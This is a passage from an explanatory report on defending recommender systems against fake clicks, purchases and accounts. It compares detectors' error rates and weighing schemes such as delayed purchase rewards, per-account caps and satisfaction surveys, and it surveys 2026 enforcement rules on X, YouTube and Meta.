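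A profile-based detector compares each account individually with the activity of ordinary users. It might flag an account that clicks on one stove and thirty unrelated products. *SemanticShield* (2025) uses a large language model to audit users. In tests on film, news and clothing data with previously unseen attacks, it caught 96.67% to 100% of the fake users and wrongly flagged 0.07% to 0.51% of the genuine ones.

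The timing of clicks can expose fakes that look plausible individually. In *Clicktok*, Nagaraja and Shah (2019) tested two defences against fraudsters who reuse genuine click traffic to produce fake clicks on advertisements. The first searches for reused timing patterns. It detected about 81% of the fake clicks in low-rate attacks, with 110 false positives per 100,000 clicks. In the second, the advertising network plants a known pattern of "bait" clicks on a user's device and watches for copies of it. This raised detection to 95% and cut false positives to at most 3 per 100,000.

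Groups of fake accounts leave traces that don't appear in any single account. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes "co-bursting", in which several fake reviewers review the same products within a short time. *Statistical Detection of Collective Data Fraud* (2020) looks at sellers instead of customers, because fake orders distort the overall distribution of a seller's transactions even if every fake buyer looks honest.

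The best evidence on group detection comes from Amazon, because the researchers knew which sellers had cheated. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) compared roughly 1,500 products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook with 2,714 competing products. They linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Sellers who buy reviews share a fairly small pool of recruits, so their products form dense clusters, while honest sellers' products draw reviewers from millions of customers.

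| Information used | Review buyers caught | Comparison products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Links between products | 80% | 16% |
| All features, including timing and images | 83% | 12% |

Sellers of some comparison products may also have bought reviews without the researchers knowing, in which case the true error rate is lower than the measured one. He and colleagues argue that links are harder to disguise than text, because a seller can ask for different wording but cannot easily recruit different reviewers.

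Detectors also become less effective as attackers adapt. In simulations for *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), a coordinated attack lowered the scores of all five detectors tested, including two designed to find groups.

### What false positives cost

A detector's *precision* is the share of flagged records that are false, and its *recall* is the share of false records that it flags.

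Cao and colleagues report precision and recall for a detector that protects a recommender based on reinforcement learning. The detector uses the sequence of the recommender's actions to look for tampering with the recommender's input vectors, so it would not find fake customers or clicks. On the beauty data, precision was 92% and recall 89% for the attack used in training, and the results were almost as good for three other attacks. Recall was only 12% for the weakest attack, but that attack had barely changed the recommendations. It is more worrying that recall fell to 40% when only 11.8% of the examples were attacks.

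Precision depends on how common false records are, which makes published figures easy to misread. If the test of Cao and colleagues contained equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences, their figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 7.8% of the normal ones. The last column below shows what the precision of each detector would be if only 1% of the records were false:

| Detector | Recall | Genuine records flagged | Precision if 1% are false |
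|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraja and Shah, reused patterns | 81% | 0.11% | 88% |
| *SemanticShield*, clothing data | 96.67% | 0.51% | 66% |
| Cao and colleagues, beauty data | 89% | 7.8% | 10% |
| He and colleagues, all features | 83% | 12% | 7% |

The detectors judge different things (clicks, users, sequences and products), so the table is not a ranking. On Amazon, the share of products with bought reviews may also be well above 1%. But attacks can be much rarer than 1%. *IndirectAD* tested attacks with 500 fake accounts on a platform of a million users. *SemanticShield*, at its error rate on the clothing data, would catch about 483 of them and flag 5,100 genuine users, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be genuine.

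The harm to those people depends on how the operator responds. They can at least appeal if it suspends their accounts. If it silently drops their clicks from training instead, they keep their accounts, but the system stops learning from them and they can't tell. People with unusual tastes probably suffer most, because their genuine profiles differ from the average. A milder response is to weight each record by the probability that it is genuine. In the example, flagged accounts would keep about 91% of their influence, which spares real users but leaves the fake accounts nearly as powerful as before.

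Detection works much less well on live platforms than in the laboratory. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement and found that five weeks later, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts involved. That was up from 13% in 2024, but rates varied widely: 82% on X, 55% on Bluesky, 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok. TikTok removed fake activity from posts that the researchers reported, but similar activity on other posts remained. Like public counters, these figures are only indirect evidence about what recommenders learn from.

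### Giving costly actions more weight

JD.com's systems already give a purchase more weight than a click. Systems can deter attackers by giving less weight to actions that are easy to fake. Raising the reward for purchases is not enough, because a fake purchase then earns more too.

In the earlier example, 143 false clicks costing $0.96 put the stove ahead of the lantern. If the camping shop ignored clicks and gave each purchase a reward of 1, the lantern would average 0.02. If one in a hundred shoppers who see the stove buys it, the manufacturer needs n false purchases such that

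(10 + n) / (1,000 + n) > 0.02

Eleven are enough, at a cost of about $213. The attack now needs far fewer false records but costs more than 200 times as much.

It needs so few because purchases are rare, which is also the main objection to relying on them. After 1,000 showings, the shop has about 200 clicks on the lantern but only 20 purchases. The shop would need about twelve times as many showings to estimate the purchase rate with the same relative precision as the click rate. New and niche products would wait longest for a fair assessment.

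Attackers also switch to faking whichever signal the system counts, as the refunded purchases on Amazon showed. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding more such campaigns using only public data. The method found 92.2% of the reviewers already known to have been recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products seen in recruitment groups. In Amazon data from 2023, about one in eight five-star reviews marked as verified purchases appeared to be part of coordinated recruitment. Requiring a purchase makes manipulation more expensive, but many sellers are evidently willing to pay for it.

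### Waiting until a purchase is final

A shop could withhold the reward for a purchase until the customer can no longer return the product. A seller who stages purchases and returns them would then gain nothing. To earn the reward, the seller would have to let the sale stand. For the stove, that would cost about $19, while staging a purchase and returning it costs little more than shipping and fees.

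The delay also applies to honest sales. With a 30-day return period, the shop would learn nothing from purchases of a new tent until it had been on sale for a month, which may be most of the season. As a compromise, the shop could give a purchase a reward of 1 immediately and the other 4 after 30 days if the customer keeps the item, so that a returned purchase would count no more than a click.

Waiting has no effect on the Amazon schemes described earlier, because they leave no return on record. No one appears to have measured how much manipulation a delay would prevent on a real platform.

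### Weighting accounts by their history

An operator can also give more weight to accounts with a record of reliable feedback. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* draws on online learning algorithms that limit each participant's influence and adjust the limit over time. A thousand accounts created yesterday would then have little effect. But the limits also discard information from genuine users, and a system that has to withstand more fake accounts discards more of it.

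New users lose the most. Imagine a beginner's tent that 30% of new customers click on, but only 10% of established ones. If the two groups see it equally often, its click rate is 20%. If each new customer counts only a tenth as much as an established one, the rate falls to

(0.1 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.10) / 1.1 ≈ 12%

The shop would underrate the tent because the people who want it are new. Attackers can let accounts age or recruit people who already have a history, as the Amazon sellers did.

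A platform can also consider how two accounts are related. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, who had been X's head of product in July, wrote that angry replies had been leading the system's reply predictor to spread provocative posts. X had therefore given the predictor fifteen times as much weight for posts by friends, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. X made the change in response to genuine anger, but it should also make replies between unconnected fake accounts relatively less valuable.

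### Capping each account's influence

Without a cap, a single account can supply all 143 clicks on the stove. If the shop counts at most c clicks per account on any one product, an attacker who needs n clicks also needs n/c accounts, rounded up. The total cost is

cost = n × price of a click + ⌈n/c⌉ × price of an account

The table uses three prices per account. The first two, which count one euro as one dollar, are roughly the lowest and highest averages that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found. The third is the price Euronews reported for passing a phone check in Japan.

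| Price of an account | No cap (1 account) | Cap of 5 (29 accounts) | Cap of 1 (143 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.97 | $1.25 | $2.39 |
| $0.72 | $1.68 | $21.84 | $103.92 |
| $4.93 | $5.89 | $143.93 | $705.95 |

A cap thus forces an attacker to buy more accounts, which protects a platform only if accounts are expensive. If they cost one cent each, even the strictest cap barely matters. The calculation also assumes that the price of a click doesn't already include the account behind it, but it may if sellers spread their clicks over many accounts. Since this cap applies to each product separately, an attacker can reuse the same 143 accounts to promote other products. A cap on an account's total influence would prevent that, but it would also limit the influence of the shop's most active customers.

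Even limiting how many of a shopper's clicks count for each product discards genuine information. A shopper who returns to a lantern three times before buying it is probably more interested than one who clicks once. If a music service counts only one play per track per account each day, an account that finishes 480 short songs a day can add only one daily play to any track, but the service also ignores a devoted fan's repeat plays.

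Some robust learners need a limit, C, on total false feedback, and caps also help an operator set it. If each account can contribute at most five clicks in total and the operator expects no more than 200 fake accounts, C is at most 1,000, the value used in the news-site example. This assumes the fake accounts respond only to items the site shows them. The operator still has to guess the number of fake accounts, but that is easier to check than the number of false clicks.

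X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, which began to replace its older revenue sharing in September 2026, pays creators when paying subscribers view their posts in the main feed. Each subscriber counts only once per post, and at least half of the post must be visible. An attacker therefore needs many paid subscriptions to inflate the payout. The rule applies to what creators earn, not to how X ranks their posts.

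### Asking users directly

Surveys measure what users think of an item instead of inferring it from their behaviour, but few people answer them. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, report a response rate of about 2% on a large commercial platform, where only one in thousands of interactions came with an answer. They trained a model to predict how each user would have rated each item, and multiplied the usual engagement reward by the predicted probability that the user was satisfied. If this probability was 0.75 or less, the reward was zero. An engagement reward of 10 becomes 9 if the probability is 0.90, and 0 if it is 0.70.

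In live tests lasting over a month, engagement that users found satisfying rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Those measures rely partly on a second prediction model, but the survey answers also improved, with five-star answers rising by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers falling by 1.89%. Without the threshold, satisfying engagement did not rise significantly.

Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on the answers identified matching videos with 63.2% precision, compared with 48.3% for the previous rules. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

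The wording of a survey question also affects how well the answers predict whether users will return. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large social platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers helped predict who would come back the next day, while answers about interest or whether a video was worth the time did not significantly help. The gain was largest for users with little history, who lose influence when a platform weights accounts by their past. In a 14-day live test, the share of reported content fell by 1.36 percentage points, though sessions per user rose by only 0.03.

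None of these three studies tested resistance to attack. Random selection should help, because an attacker cannot choose when a fake account receives a survey. But a low response rate works in the attacker's favour. If 0.1% of the accounts that receive a survey are fake and all of them answer, while only 2% of genuine users do, the fake accounts supply

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.8%

of the answers, almost 50 times their share of the accounts.

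Fake viewing time can also distort predictions of satisfaction. The model of Christakopoulou and colleagues bases its predictions partly on the time a person spent on an item, so faking that time could raise both the prediction and the engagement reward it multiplies. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) notes that most existing approaches still rely on behaviour-based proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline training. A threshold like the one above still offers some protection, because if the model has learned from honest answers that viewers dislike a video, fake viewing time brings no reward until the prediction rises above 0.75.

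### Platform enforcement in 2026

The large platforms ban the trade in engagement but differ in how they treat creators who ask for it. Google's *Spam Policy* for YouTube prohibits offering rewards for likes, views or subscriptions, and schemes in which creators subscribe to each other, but it allows creators to ask viewers to like or subscribe. X's payment programme bars creators who repeatedly ask users to like, reply or repost.

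X enforces that rule automatically. Bier announced in July 2026 that users who posted three or more solicitations, such as promises to follow everyone who replies, would be removed from the revenue-sharing programme then in force and referred for possible suspension (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). Bier said that Grok, X's AI system, had become better at finding such posts. Real people write the replies to these posts, so a search for fake accounts would miss them. Later that month, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically (Fernandez, 2026, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*). Search Engine Journal noted in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* that some spammers had been using Grok to write their replies.

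X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits exchanging or paying for likes, views and follows. It lets one person run up to ten accounts for different purposes, so a cap on each account's influence would still allow that person ten times as much unless X also linked the accounts. When X detects suspicious activity, it can require the user to provide a phone number or solve a puzzle, restrict the reach of posts, or suspend the account, and users can appeal. Meta's spam policy bans buying, selling or exchanging engagement and restricts accounts that act at very high frequency. It also allows restrictions at lower frequencies when there are other signs of spam. This makes it harder to escape detection by slowing down, but puts more genuine users at risk of being restricted by mistake.

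X's rules don't give an error rate for its automated detection or specify whether views it excludes from payments still influence its recommendations.
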